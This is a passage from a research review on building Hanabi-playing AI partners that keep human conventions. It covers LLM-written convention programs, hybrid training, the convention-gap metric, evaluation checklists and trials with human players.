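A program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how written conventions become code. The program keeps a list of what each card could be. Suppose the blue stack has reached 2, one blue 4 is in the discard pile, and Alice names blue, touching only Bob's chop. The program treats this as either a play hint for the blue 3 or a save hint for the last blue 4. It rules out the blue 5 because players must save a 5 by naming its rank. If later events contradict an inference about the partner's hand, the program goes back to the literal content of the hints.

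These are the two-player averages for the four strongest models:

| Model | H-Group text | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
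| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

The text raised every model's score with the bot, by 7.6 points on average. With the text, Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, wrote programs that came within a point of the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues tested methods that used no human games, and none reached 6 points with the bot.

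Weaker models couldn't use the text as well. When the models had the conventions, the average self-play score of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs fell from 13.82 to 1.54, and that of Claude Sonnet 5's programs fell from 16.80 to 11.47. This is probably because a program that only partly implements the conventions plays cards in response to signals that its partner didn't intend. Sonnet's programs still improved with the bot, where their score rose from 6.02 to 12.79.

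Revision also helped some models more than others. Without the text, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17.45 in self-play when it had to write the program in a single step and 21.93 after testing and revising it. GPT-6 Astra improved only from 19.23 to 19.69.

### Why the text didn't help with the human proxies

When Fable had the text, its programs' score with the human proxies fell from 19.34 to 18.17. The drop is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. Opus 5's programs also did worse with the text, while those by the two GPT models did better. The average change across the four models was close to zero, which is puzzling because the text helped so much with the bot.

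One possible reason is that the proxies, like the people they learned from, don't play strictly by Level 1. Dizdarević and colleagues went through one proxy game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the conventions. On one turn, a player gave a hint that, under the conventions, focused on the red 3 on the partner's chop, although the red 2 had to be played first. The partner ignored the focus rule and played the red 2. A program that takes every hint to mean exactly what the conventions say will misread such a partner more often than a cautious program will.

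Chirra and colleagues also gave the two conditions different instructions. They told agents that had the text to assume that partners shared the Level 1 conventions, and asked the others for a program that would work with partners whose conventions were unknown. One of Fable's programs from the condition without the text gives less weight to its interpretation of the partner's hints after a card it marked as playable fails, and stops using that interpretation after a second failure. This should help with an inconsistent partner. Researchers could separate the effect of the text from that of the instructions by supplying the text but still telling agents to prepare for partners who don't follow it.

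### What the models already knew

The programs written without the text still contain human conventions, because the language models had already learned about Hanabi in training. Fable's programs averaged 14.87 with the bot before the model received any documentation. One of them predicts which card the partner will discard next and stores its position in a variable whose name begins with "chop", the H-Group term for that card.

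Chirra and colleagues tested this knowledge directly with 12 questions about the Level 1 conventions and 12 worked examples. In one example, the stacks are at red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2. Alice names 4 and touches only Bob's second-oldest card, which is not his chop. Bob should conclude that it is the red, green or blue 4. The four models they tested earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling conventions but got only 42% to 75% of the examples right.

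The models had therefore learned most of the conventions but often misapplied them. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the examples. When paired with the bot, it also gained the most from the documentation, 11 points, which suggests that the documentation made up for gaps in what it had learned. Prior knowledge may also make separate runs more consistent with each other, since they draw on the same training.

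This makes it hard to predict how well the method would work for a group whose conventions aren't on the internet. In Overcooked V2, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard layouts, yet its programs agreed across runs better than the methods designed for that. This is good evidence that it can write compatible programs in general, but those tests didn't involve written conventions. Researchers could test how much the text contributes in Hanabi by using an invented system, for example one that puts the chop at the other end of the hand, and a bot that follows it.

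### Self-play guided by the program

The programs written with the text follow the conventions well, but in self-play they average about three to six points less than the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game reveals about the cards. A network with memory can learn to do this over billions of moves, so they combined the programs with such a network.

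Their hybrid method trains a network in self-play and adds an imitation loss:

$$L=L_{\text{self-play}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\ln\pi(a_{\text{program}}\mid\tau)\right].$$

Here the first term falls as the self-play score rises, and a_program is the move the program would make in the same situation. They set λ to 0.2 and used PPO with a large entropy bonus, as in high-entropy training.

The average 𝔼 is over positions from the network's own games. The program can supply a move in any position the network reaches during training, whereas a clone must extrapolate to positions missing from the human records. The program's moves may be poor in unusual positions, but they follow the same written rules as in any other.

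Chirra and colleagues trained six hybrids guided by Astra's programs and six guided by Fable's, all from the condition with the text:

| Policy | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra's programs | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid from Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Fable's programs | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
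| Hybrid from Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The hybrids score higher than the programs they learned from in every column, and the bot scores higher with them than with a copy of itself. Agents trained with high entropy but without a program average only 11.64 with the proxies and 4.41 with the bot.

The Level 1 conventions can't be the main reason the text didn't help the programs with the proxies, because hybrids guided by Level 1 programs scored three to four points more with the proxies than the programs did. The programs' weaker play, or too rigid a reading of hints, is a more likely cause. Chirra and colleagues report no hybrids guided by programs written without the text, so it is unclear how much of the hybrids' success with the proxies depends on the written conventions.

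Training for score didn't erode the finesse either. In three-player games, Astra's programs with the text started a simple finesse at 43% of their opportunities, compared with 0.35% for the programs without it. The hybrids guided by the programs with the text started one at 58.5% of opportunities, close to the bot's 56.5%.

### What human conventions cost in points

The hybrids give a better estimate of this cost than the policies trained with a penalty for leaving a clone, because Chirra and colleagues tested them alongside self-play policies:

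| Players | Self-play without a program | Hybrid from Astra's programs | Difference | Hybrid with bot | Astra's programs with bot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 0.20 | 21.97 | 19.98 |
| 3 | 24.66 | 24.38 | 0.28 | 22.91 | 22.72 |
| 4 | 24.54 | 24.14 | 0.40 | 22.28 | 22.40 |
| 5 | 23.70 | 23.16 | 0.54 | 20.03 | 20.91 |

With two players, the hybrid scores a fifth of a point lower in self-play but about 10 points higher with the proxies and 17 higher with the bot. That trade is worthwhile for anyone building a partner for hanab.live players. The self-play loss grows with the number of players, perhaps because private codes are more useful when several partners read the same hint.

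These differences are an inexact measure of how many points are lost by following the conventions. Some of the points may be lost by copying the programs' mistakes, in which case the conventions themselves account for fewer. The hybrids may also have dropped conventions that lose many points, in which case a policy that kept them all would score lower. Chirra and colleagues report results for only one weight, so they don't show how the score changes as a policy follows the program more closely. With five players, the hybrid scores almost a point less with the bot than the programs do, which may be a sign of convention drift that a higher weight could prevent.

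## Measuring whether human conventions survived

Developers can check in several ways whether a policy has kept human conventions, but a policy can pass most of these checks even if it has lost the rarer conventions.

### Predicting human moves

This check needs only recorded games that the policy didn't train on. At every turn, the builder gives the policy the information the person had and compares its most likely move with the person's. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because people often have several sensible moves. Dizdarević and colleagues report that the two-player human proxies ranked the person's move first 63% of the time, in the top two 82%, and in the top four 95%.

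The test always continues from the move the person made. If the policy would have blundered on turn 10, the test records one miss, and turn 11 starts as if the blunder hadn't happened. In a real game, the policy would have to recover from it. Among the methods trained on 1,000 human games, accuracy shows the same mismatch with score as the loss on human moves did earlier:

| Method | Human moves predicted | Average score with proxies |
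|---|---:|---:|
| Clone | 46% | 2.12 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 40% | 12.76 |
| Best response to the clone | 25% | 19.41 |

Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a rare convention such as the finesse, so builders should also report accuracy separately for the turns where each convention applies.

### Playing with a clone

Cross-play with a clone tests whether a partner that learned from people can understand the policy. It showed that the policies trained with little or no penalty had drifted from human conventions, which accuracy alone might not have established.

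A low score can also occur because the clone itself breaks down. When Dizdarević and colleagues paired clones with human proxies, the teams tended to either coordinate very well or fail completely. In three-player games with two clones and one proxy, the median score was at least 17 for every combination, but the means were much lower because many games scored zero. A builder should therefore record the median and the number of zero-score games as well as the mean.

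A drop in score shows that the partners' signals don't match, but not which signals are responsible. The test also can't detect the loss of a convention that the clone never learned. For example, if the clone doesn't give finesses, ignoring them won't lower a policy's score.

### Two summary statistics

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies with people on two statistics that a builder can calculate from game logs:

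- **Information per play** is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that the player knows on playing it. A card known only to be red counts as 0.5.
- **Communicativeness** is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint, out of those on which a hint token is available.

| | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, two players | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
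| People, three players | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The statistics are too coarse to support the conclusion that the proxies and people have similar strategies. Suppose Alice's red hint touches two new cards in Bob's hand, neither on his chop. An H-Group player plays the left one, while a policy with the opposite rule plays the right one. Both can produce the same statistics with partners of their own kind, since each gives one hint and plays one card with one known attribute. If they play together, they misread each other's hints.

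A large difference from human play is more informative than a match. When the level-1 policy from off-belief learning plays a card, both its colour and rank are known more than 60% of the time, so the policy's information per play must be above 0.6. The policy clearly doesn't take the risks that people on hanab.live take.

### A move-by-move audit

A reviewer who knows the conventions can go through a game and judge each move. In the proxy game that Dizdarević and colleagues reviewed, the 88% mentioned earlier stands for 58 of 66 moves. These were the eight violations, counting the first turn as turn 0:

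| Turn | What the proxy did | Convention it broke |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gave what looked like a save hint for a 2, but duplicated a yellow 2 | Good touch |
| 6 | Left a red 2 on its partner's chop, where the partner discarded it | Save hint |
| 19 | Gave a hint that focused on the wrong card | Focus |
| 20 | Played a red 2 when the focus was the red 3 on its chop | Focus |
| 35, 37, 39 | Gave two other hints and then discarded instead of playing a blue 3 | Response to a play hint |
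| 60 | Named green, which its partner read as a play hint for a useless green 1 | Play hint |

The researchers consider these mistakes human-like because most of them came from confusing one convention with another. But they didn't audit a human game in the same way, so it is unclear whether 88% is high or low for a hanab.live player.

The percentage also depends on how the reviewer counts. From turn 35 to turn 39, the reviewer counted three violations for a single blue 3, which the proxy played after another hint. On turn 61, the other proxy played the useless green 1, believing it was the green 3. That must have lost a life, but the move counts as a success because it followed the convention.

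Many of the successes were moves that a player who ignored conventions would also have made, including 13 discards from the chop and several plays of cards that the proxy already knew were playable. The audit records no case of a proxy following or breaking the finesse, so it gives no evidence about whether the proxies kept that convention. Counting how often a policy uses a convention when it has the chance, as Chirra and colleagues did for the simple finesse, avoids this problem.

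### How the convention gap works

Fukushima and colleagues introduced the convention gap in September 2026. It compares how often plays fail with how often they should have failed if the players had known only the literal content of the hints:

$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

N is the number of plays, and p̂ᵢ is the probability that play i fails, given the hints and the visible cards. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose five plays have literal failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one of them fails. The average probability is 40% and the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

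To see where a probability comes from, suppose hints have told Bob that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Alice's hand and the discard pile show one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Bob drew his other cards after those hints, so he knows nothing about them. He counts the copies he can't see:

| Card | Unseen copies | Playable now? |
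|---|---:|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight copies are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If Bob and players like him fail on only 10% of such plays, the gap is +52.5 points.

Hints about Bob's other cards can change the probability. If he knew that another card in his hand was the last unseen red 2, this card couldn't be the red 2, and the probability would rise to 5/7. The exact method therefore counts every possible hand. Treating each card separately is simpler, but would have put the gap for human pairs at 28.2 points instead of 26.2.

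### When the expected gap is zero

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what the moves themselves reveal, such as which cards a hint touches.
3. The player whose plays count uses only the game record, with no outside information.

The reason is Bayes' rule. After a given series of moves, the probability of a deal is

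$$P(\text{deal}\mid\text{record})\propto P(\text{deal})\times P(\text{partner's choices}\mid\text{deal}).$$

A fair shuffle makes the first factor the same for every deal. Under the second condition, the other factor is the same for every deal that fits the record, so all those deals are equally likely, as the literal calculation assumes. The third condition ensures that the player's own choice of card doesn't depend on anything else about the deal.

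A partner meets the second condition by picking one of Bob's cards at random and naming its colour or rank. Picking at random from the legal hints doesn't quite meet it. A hand with fewer colours allows fewer hints, so the choice carries a little information about the hand.

The researchers checked the theorem by simulating partners that met its conditions, along with six kinds of player that took very different risks. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 points. When the partner chose legal hints at random, the gap was between +0.10 and +0.53 points.

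### Why a positive gap doesn't prove a convention

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a positive gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. This can happen without a shared convention. In one simulation, the gap was +15.5 points when one program hinted at playable cards and the other always played the newest card touched by the last hint. The two programs didn't share a way of reading hints, because the hinting program itself plays only cards it knows are safe.

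Two copies of a policy that share a private code, such as naming blue to mean "play your leftmost card", will also beat the literal odds, so a large gap in self-play is no evidence that the policy's conventions are human.

A gap of zero also doesn't prove that a policy uses no conventions. A player who plays only cards that are certain to be playable always has a gap of zero, even if the partner's hints carry a lot of extra meaning. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When level 1 of off-belief learning played with level 5, level 1's overall gap on its own plays was +0.1 points. Its gap was −19.5 points on cards that no hint had touched, but small positive gaps on its many other plays offset this.

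### The main results

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for human pairs on hanab.live, for the five levels of off-belief learning in self-play, and for pairs of hand-written programs:

| Players | Average literal failure probability | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
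| Off-belief level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |
| Pairs of hand-written programs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

From level 2 upwards, the gap grows because the agents play cards that look riskier, while their failure rate hardly changes. The size of the gap doesn't measure skill, since level 5 has a smaller gap than the average human pair but scores higher. The figure for the hand-written programs is weak evidence of what their hints conveyed, because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed.

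On turns when people played a card, the card that looked safest from the literal content of hints alone would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they chose. They must have had information beyond that literal content, although on a public website some of it could have come from chat or from how long a partner took to move.

Bots can easily contaminate such a sample. The researchers collected 1,055 completed games, of which 457 included plays by known bots, many of which follow the written conventions. They removed those games, then removed the plays of 29 more accounts that looked automated. With only the first filter, the gap would have been +27.5 points. Anyone who trains a clone on games from the site needs the same filters.

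### Where people and off-belief agents differ

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation. The last two rows of the table overlap with the others:

| When the player plays the card | Share of plays, people | Gap, people | Share of plays, level 5 | Gap, level 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just after a colour hint touches it | 29.0% | +40.9 | 40.4% | +40.3 |
| Just after a rank hint touches it | 24.5% | +20.1 | 24.3% | +11.9 |
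| Some time after a hint touched it | 41.1% | +16.8 | 33.7% | +6.4 |
| No hint has touched it, newest card | 2.9% | +48.8 | 0.8% | +23.5 |
| No hint has touched it, older card | 2.5% | +43.2 | 0.7% | +18.3 |
| Just after a colour hint to a different card | 2.64% | +61.3 | 0.28% | +13.7 |
| Just after a rank hint to a different card | 1.33% | +41.1 | 0.19% | +10.3 |

People and level 5 have almost the same gap when they play a card straight after a colour hint touches it, as expected if both take the hint to mean "play this". The gaps differ most when the colour hint touched another card, and level 5 makes such plays only about a tenth as often as people do.

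In the clearest finesse-like case, a player gives a colour hint that touches one card, and their partner immediately plays a different card that no hint has touched. Judged by the literal content of the hints, these plays would fail 69.6% of the time, but the 193 human examples (2.1% of all human plays) failed only 5.7% of the time. The gap is +63.9 points, compared with +6.1 for level 5.

The human gap on unhinted cards is stronger evidence for a convention than the overall gap. If partners were merely hinting at playable cards, the cards they didn't hint at would be less likely to be playable, so the gap on those cards would be negative. This happened at level 1, where the gap was −13.9 points on the newest card. The human gap is positive, which fits the rule that H-Group teaches.

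Players seem to bring these conventions with them instead of working them out together. The gap was still +22.1 points among pairs who appeared together only once in the data and whose members each appeared in at most two games. The two sets of hanab.live games compared earlier also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.97 across situations.

Broad categories can hide a convention. Level 5 has a gap of only +6.4 points on cards that received a hint some time earlier. But when it knows only the colour of such a card and plays it after waiting at least one turn, the gap is +62.2 points. It has already identified most of the other cards in the category, so playing them involves no risk. A builder should therefore separate cards by what the player knows about them as well as by when the hint came.

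### What clones of human play keep and lose

Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released human games to see which conventions imitation preserves. It scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with the level-5 policy and measured only the clone's plays:

| When the player plays the card | Gap, people | Gap, clone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Just after a colour hint to a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
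| Just after a rank hint to a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| No hint has touched it, newest card | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| No hint has touched it, older card | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the most common convention. When a colour hint had just touched its newest card and it played that card, its gap was +59.9 points, slightly above level 5's +56.8. But when it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes play such cards, but not when they do.

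A clone of level 5, trained the same way on a similar number of games, largely reproduced the pattern of the policy it copied, so the training method can preserve conventions that appear often enough. Only about 2% of plays in the released human games are of unhinted cards, which probably left the human clone with too few examples.

The choice of partner makes the result harder to interpret. Level 5 hardly ever hints at one card to get another played. A human clone that had learned the finesse could mistake an ordinary hint from level 5 for a finesse, play an unhinted card and fail. The level-5 clone's result doesn't rule this out, because that clone played with a partner whose conventions it had learned. Pairing the human clone with a partner that does give finesses, such as the Will-Hanabi bot, would show whether the clone had lost the convention or had applied it with the wrong partner.

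More data may also help. The correlation between the level-5 clone's profile and the original's rose from 0.84 to 0.97 as the clone's training set grew from 1,858 games to 20,000. The researchers didn't test the human proxies, which learned from many more human games and were then trained further for score. If the proxies have lost the finesse too, a policy can score well with them without having learned the finesse.

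### What happens when agents can't use a convention

The gap shows where plays succeed more often than their literal odds, but not how much the score depends on those plays. The blocking experiments described earlier help to measure this. Fukushima and Puphal ran them with level-5 agents, using the same 1,000 decks each time.

The situation that contributed most to the gap accounted for 12.6% of plays, with a gap of about 57 points. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocks at the same rate lowered the score by 0.27, and the remaining 0.12 could be due to chance.

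The loss was larger when they blocked several situations at once:

| Blocked situations | Change in score | Convention gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 21.3 |
| The largest contributor | −0.39 | 18.9 |
| The second largest | −0.36 | 19.0 |
| Both together | −1.11 | 15.9 |
| The top eight together | −1.84 | 14.3 |

Blocking the top eight one at a time lowered the score by only 0.77 points in total, because the agents could often get the same card played another way.

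When the researchers stopped the agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint touched it, the agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, and the score fell by 2.03 points. A broader ban stopped them from ever playing a card known only by colour hints, so they could not get around it by waiting. With this ban, the score fell by 5.77 points, and the gap shrank to 3.5.

The size of a convention's gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a team would lose without it. The experiment also can't measure the value of the finesse, because level 5 makes such plays too rarely to block. The exact losses apply only to agents that can't retrain, since agents that could practise without the blocked plays would probably lose less.

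### A checklist for builders

A builder should start with human games by the intended partners, remove the bots, and calculate every human figure with the same code and scoring rule used for the policy. The checks below cover different kinds of loss:

| Check | Encouraging result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human moves predicted, overall and where each convention applies | Close to the clone's share in each situation | Failures in positions that people rarely reach |
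| Mean, median and zero-score games with two clones | At least as good as each clone with its own copy | Conventions that the clones never learned |
| Information per play and communicativeness | Close to the human figures | Different codes that produce the same statistics |
| Convention gap by situation, in self-play and with a partner that follows the human conventions | Close to the human profile with both partners | Helpful hints that involve no convention |
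| Test positions for each important convention | Uses and answers it about as often as people do | Conventions that nobody thought to test |
| Audit of several games, mixed with human games | The reviewer finds similar mistakes in both | Conventions that didn't come up |

Test positions work best in pairs. To test the focus rule, a builder could put the policy in Alice's seat at the start of a game and give Bob a red 1 to the left of a red 4, with neither card on his chop. An H-Group player can name red to get Bob to play the 1. If the builder then swaps the two cards, naming red would make Bob play the 4, so a policy that still names red isn't following the focus rule.

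When the checks disagree, how they disagree helps identify the problem. A policy that predicts people well but often scores zero with them has probably copied their moves without learning to recover from mistakes. A policy whose gap is large in self-play but much smaller with the Will-Hanabi bot probably relies on a private code.

For a rare convention, the builder should count the plays that use it before looking at the gap. If a two-player policy made finesse-like plays as often as people do, 1,000 games with 25 plays each would contain about 530 of them. A policy that makes only a few dozen has largely stopped using the convention, even if those plays succeed.

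## Testing with people

Clones, proxies and hand-written bots are only substitutes for human partners. Researchers have tested Hanabi agents with people since 2017, but with different players, questions and scoring rules, so scores from separate trials are hard to compare. For example, *Reinforcement Learning On Human Decision Models For Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* describes an agent that trained with a clone of one person and averaged 16.5 points with people it had never met. An Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 in an earlier trial, but it played with different people, so the difference is not evidence that the first agent is better.

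### Twenty players and paired decks

Hu and colleagues ran that earlier trial with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, and was told nothing about either beforehand. Some shuffles are much easier than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent. The researchers also alternated which agent came first.

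| Partner | Average score | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other-Play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

When both teams played the same deck, the Other-Play team scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice. If the agents were equally good, a result this favourable to Other-Play would occur about four times in 1,000. The evidence is strong for such a small trial, because the difference was large and using the same decks removed most of the luck of the deal. But it applies only to the two policies the researchers picked, and other training runs might have done better or worse.

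The averages use partial scoring. Under strict scoring, the self-play teams could have averaged at most 3.75 points, since only 15% of their games avoided a zero. The Other-Play teams could have averaged at most 13.75.

### piKL3 with strangers and with experts

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports two trials of piKL3, both with strict scoring. For the first, the researchers recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook adverts, the Board Game Arena forum and two Hanabi Discord channels. They also hired experts who had each played for more than 500 hours.

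Each tester played one game with an expert, one with piKL3 and one with an ordinary best response to a clone, in random order. Everyone had a random username and nobody could chat. The programs paused before each move, usually longer when several moves looked about equally good, so that testers couldn't identify them by their speed.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
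|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 2 newcomers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The paper concludes that piKL3 outperformed human experts as a partner for a varied group. It led by 2.64 points, but the standard errors of the two averages were 1.28 and 1.47. If the games were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.95, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing each tester's own games might give a more precise answer, but that can't be done from the published averages. The two programs were only 0.45 points apart, which is far too close to rank them.

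The overall result also depends on who signed up. Expert testers did best with other experts, while everyone else did better with the programs. A quarter of the testers were experts. If more than about 56% had been experts and each group's average had stayed the same, human experts would have come out ahead of piKL3.

The researchers suggest that experts understand each other easily because their community has settled on a few well-known systems. Their programs learned from games on Board Game Arena, where fewer experts play. The experts' lead of 3.85 points over piKL3 is uncertain because it is based on 14 games with each partner. The pattern is still consistent with the idea that a policy works best with the kind of people whose games it learned from.

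In the second trial, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games, knew which one they were playing with, and earned $0.60 a point:

| Partner | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best response to a clone | 111 | 21.21 | 22.5% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 | 31.9% |

The paper gives p-values of 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, and calls both results suggestive. These values match one-sided tests, which check only whether piKL3 is better, and two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. The calculation also seems to treat every game as independent, although the 224 games could have come from as few as 12 people. The trial shows that experts can score well with both programs, but it is weak evidence that piKL3 is the better partner.

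### Which hints people can read

The best evidence on individual hints comes from an older experiment. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, tested hand-written agents with 224 people in 1,211 games. The public records, which include some later games, cover three agents:

- **Outer** hints at playable cards when it can, but chooses at random between naming the colour and the rank.
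- **Intentional** decides what it wants the person to do with each card, predicts how they would react to each possible hint, and avoids hints that would make them play or discard the wrong card.
- **Full** chooses hints in the same way, and also treats the hints it receives as requests to play or discard.

Suppose no card is on the table, and Bob holds a red 1, a red 4 and no other 1s. Outer may name red, which leaves Bob to guess which of the two to play. If Intentional predicts that a red hint would make Bob play the 4, it names 1 instead.

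Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 of these games in 2026. They calculated the convention gap (expected minus actual failures) for people's plays with each agent:

| Partner | Expected failures | Actual failures | Hinted cards that were playable | Failures when people played straight after a hint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 59.3% | 8.3% |
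| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 57.4% | 7.6% |

People chose plays that looked about equally risky with all three partners, but those plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints ruled out 39% of the possibilities for the whole hand on average, slightly more than the other agents' hints. But they touched more cards, 1.78 per hint instead of 1.52, and fewer of those cards were playable. A hint that singles out the right card can help a human partner more than one that narrows down the whole hand.

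The same pattern appears within individual players. Twenty-two people played at least three games with both Full and Outer, and all 22 beat the literal odds by more when they played with Full. This comparison matters because two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. The conclusion also holds when each person is given equal weight or when those two are left out.

The agents differed in other ways too, such as how they chose discards, so the experiment doesn't prove that predicting the person's reaction caused the improvement. The better agents also didn't make more elaborate conventions work. When people played a card that no hint had touched, the play failed 84.3% of the time, compared with an expected 72.2%. In the hanab.live games between people, such plays failed only 22.3% of the time, but those players had learned a shared system, which the people in this experiment didn't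 have with the agents. The results for Intentional and Full show what a partner can achieve with helpful hints alone.

### The partner people prefer

People may not score best with the partner they enjoy most. According to NC State, the researchers' university, participants found Full more fun and more intentional than the other programs. But in the larger set of games, Intentional had the highest average under strict scoring, at 12.1 points, and Outer had the lowest, at 2.9. Full takes more risks when it plays cards, and 15.4% of its plays failed, whereas Intentional almost never plays a card that isn't certain to be safe.

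Siu and colleagues studied this difference directly in 2021. Twenty-nine people each played a practice game, then three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a strong hand-written program. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the researchers varied the order. After each game, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I understand the agent's intentions". At the end, they compared the two partners.

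The trial found no significant difference in score between the agents. But participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it understood them better. They were split only on which agent took more mental effort. Some found Other-Play less demanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", after Other-Play kept ignoring their hints.

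Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. Nineteen of the 29 participants counted as experts, so a group of beginners might have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

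The lack of a significant score difference doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, especially as the researchers didn't give both agents the same decks. But score was also only weakly related to opinion within the trial. Its correlation with ratings of the statement "The team is playing well" was 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in those ratings.

A much larger trial by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) also found that score only weakly predicts what people think of a partner. The researchers first measured eight agents without any human players. Then 241 people played eight games each with two of the agents, without knowing which ones, and could press a button to flag a questionable move. Three measures predicted people's preferences better than the final score did: how varied an agent's moves were, how often it made plainly inferior moves, and how well it played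 with other programs.

People rated agents trained by off-belief learning highly and again gave Other-Play agents low ratings, so they don't seem to object to learned partners in general. The ratings also fit the tests with human proxies, in which off-belief learning scored about seven points more on average than Other-Play.

### Predictable partners and human-looking ones

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed a questionnaire for rating partners and tried it on 94 students. Each student played two games with another person, two with a hand-written agent called Piers and two with a version of Rainbow that had learned by playing with Piers. Ratings ran from 1 to 6:

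| Partner | Overall cooperativity | Predictability | Student's own contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another person | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Students found Piers as predictable as a person, though slightly less cooperative overall. Rainbow did far worse on both. It had trained with a single partner, so its low ratings don't show how people would rate learned agents in general. The last column shows that people rate their own cooperation highly whoever they play with, so these self-ratings are little use for comparing agents.

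After each pair of games, the researchers told the students whether their partner had been a person or a program, and then asked for ratings. The small advantage of human partners over Piers may therefore partly reflect attitudes to machines. Such attitudes can't explain the difference between Piers and Rainbow, because students knew that both were programs.

Researchers can also ask people whether their partner seemed human. In a 2019 study by Liang, Proft and colleagues, 41% of people who played with an agent based on Grice's ideas about implied meaning thought it was human, compared with 24% for a baseline that chose hints by how much uncertainty they removed. Fukushima and colleagues give these figures and report 246 completed surveys. Intent-based hints evidently made the partner seem more human, though most people still took it for a program. According to Siu and colleagues, this difference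 was the only significant survey result the study reported.

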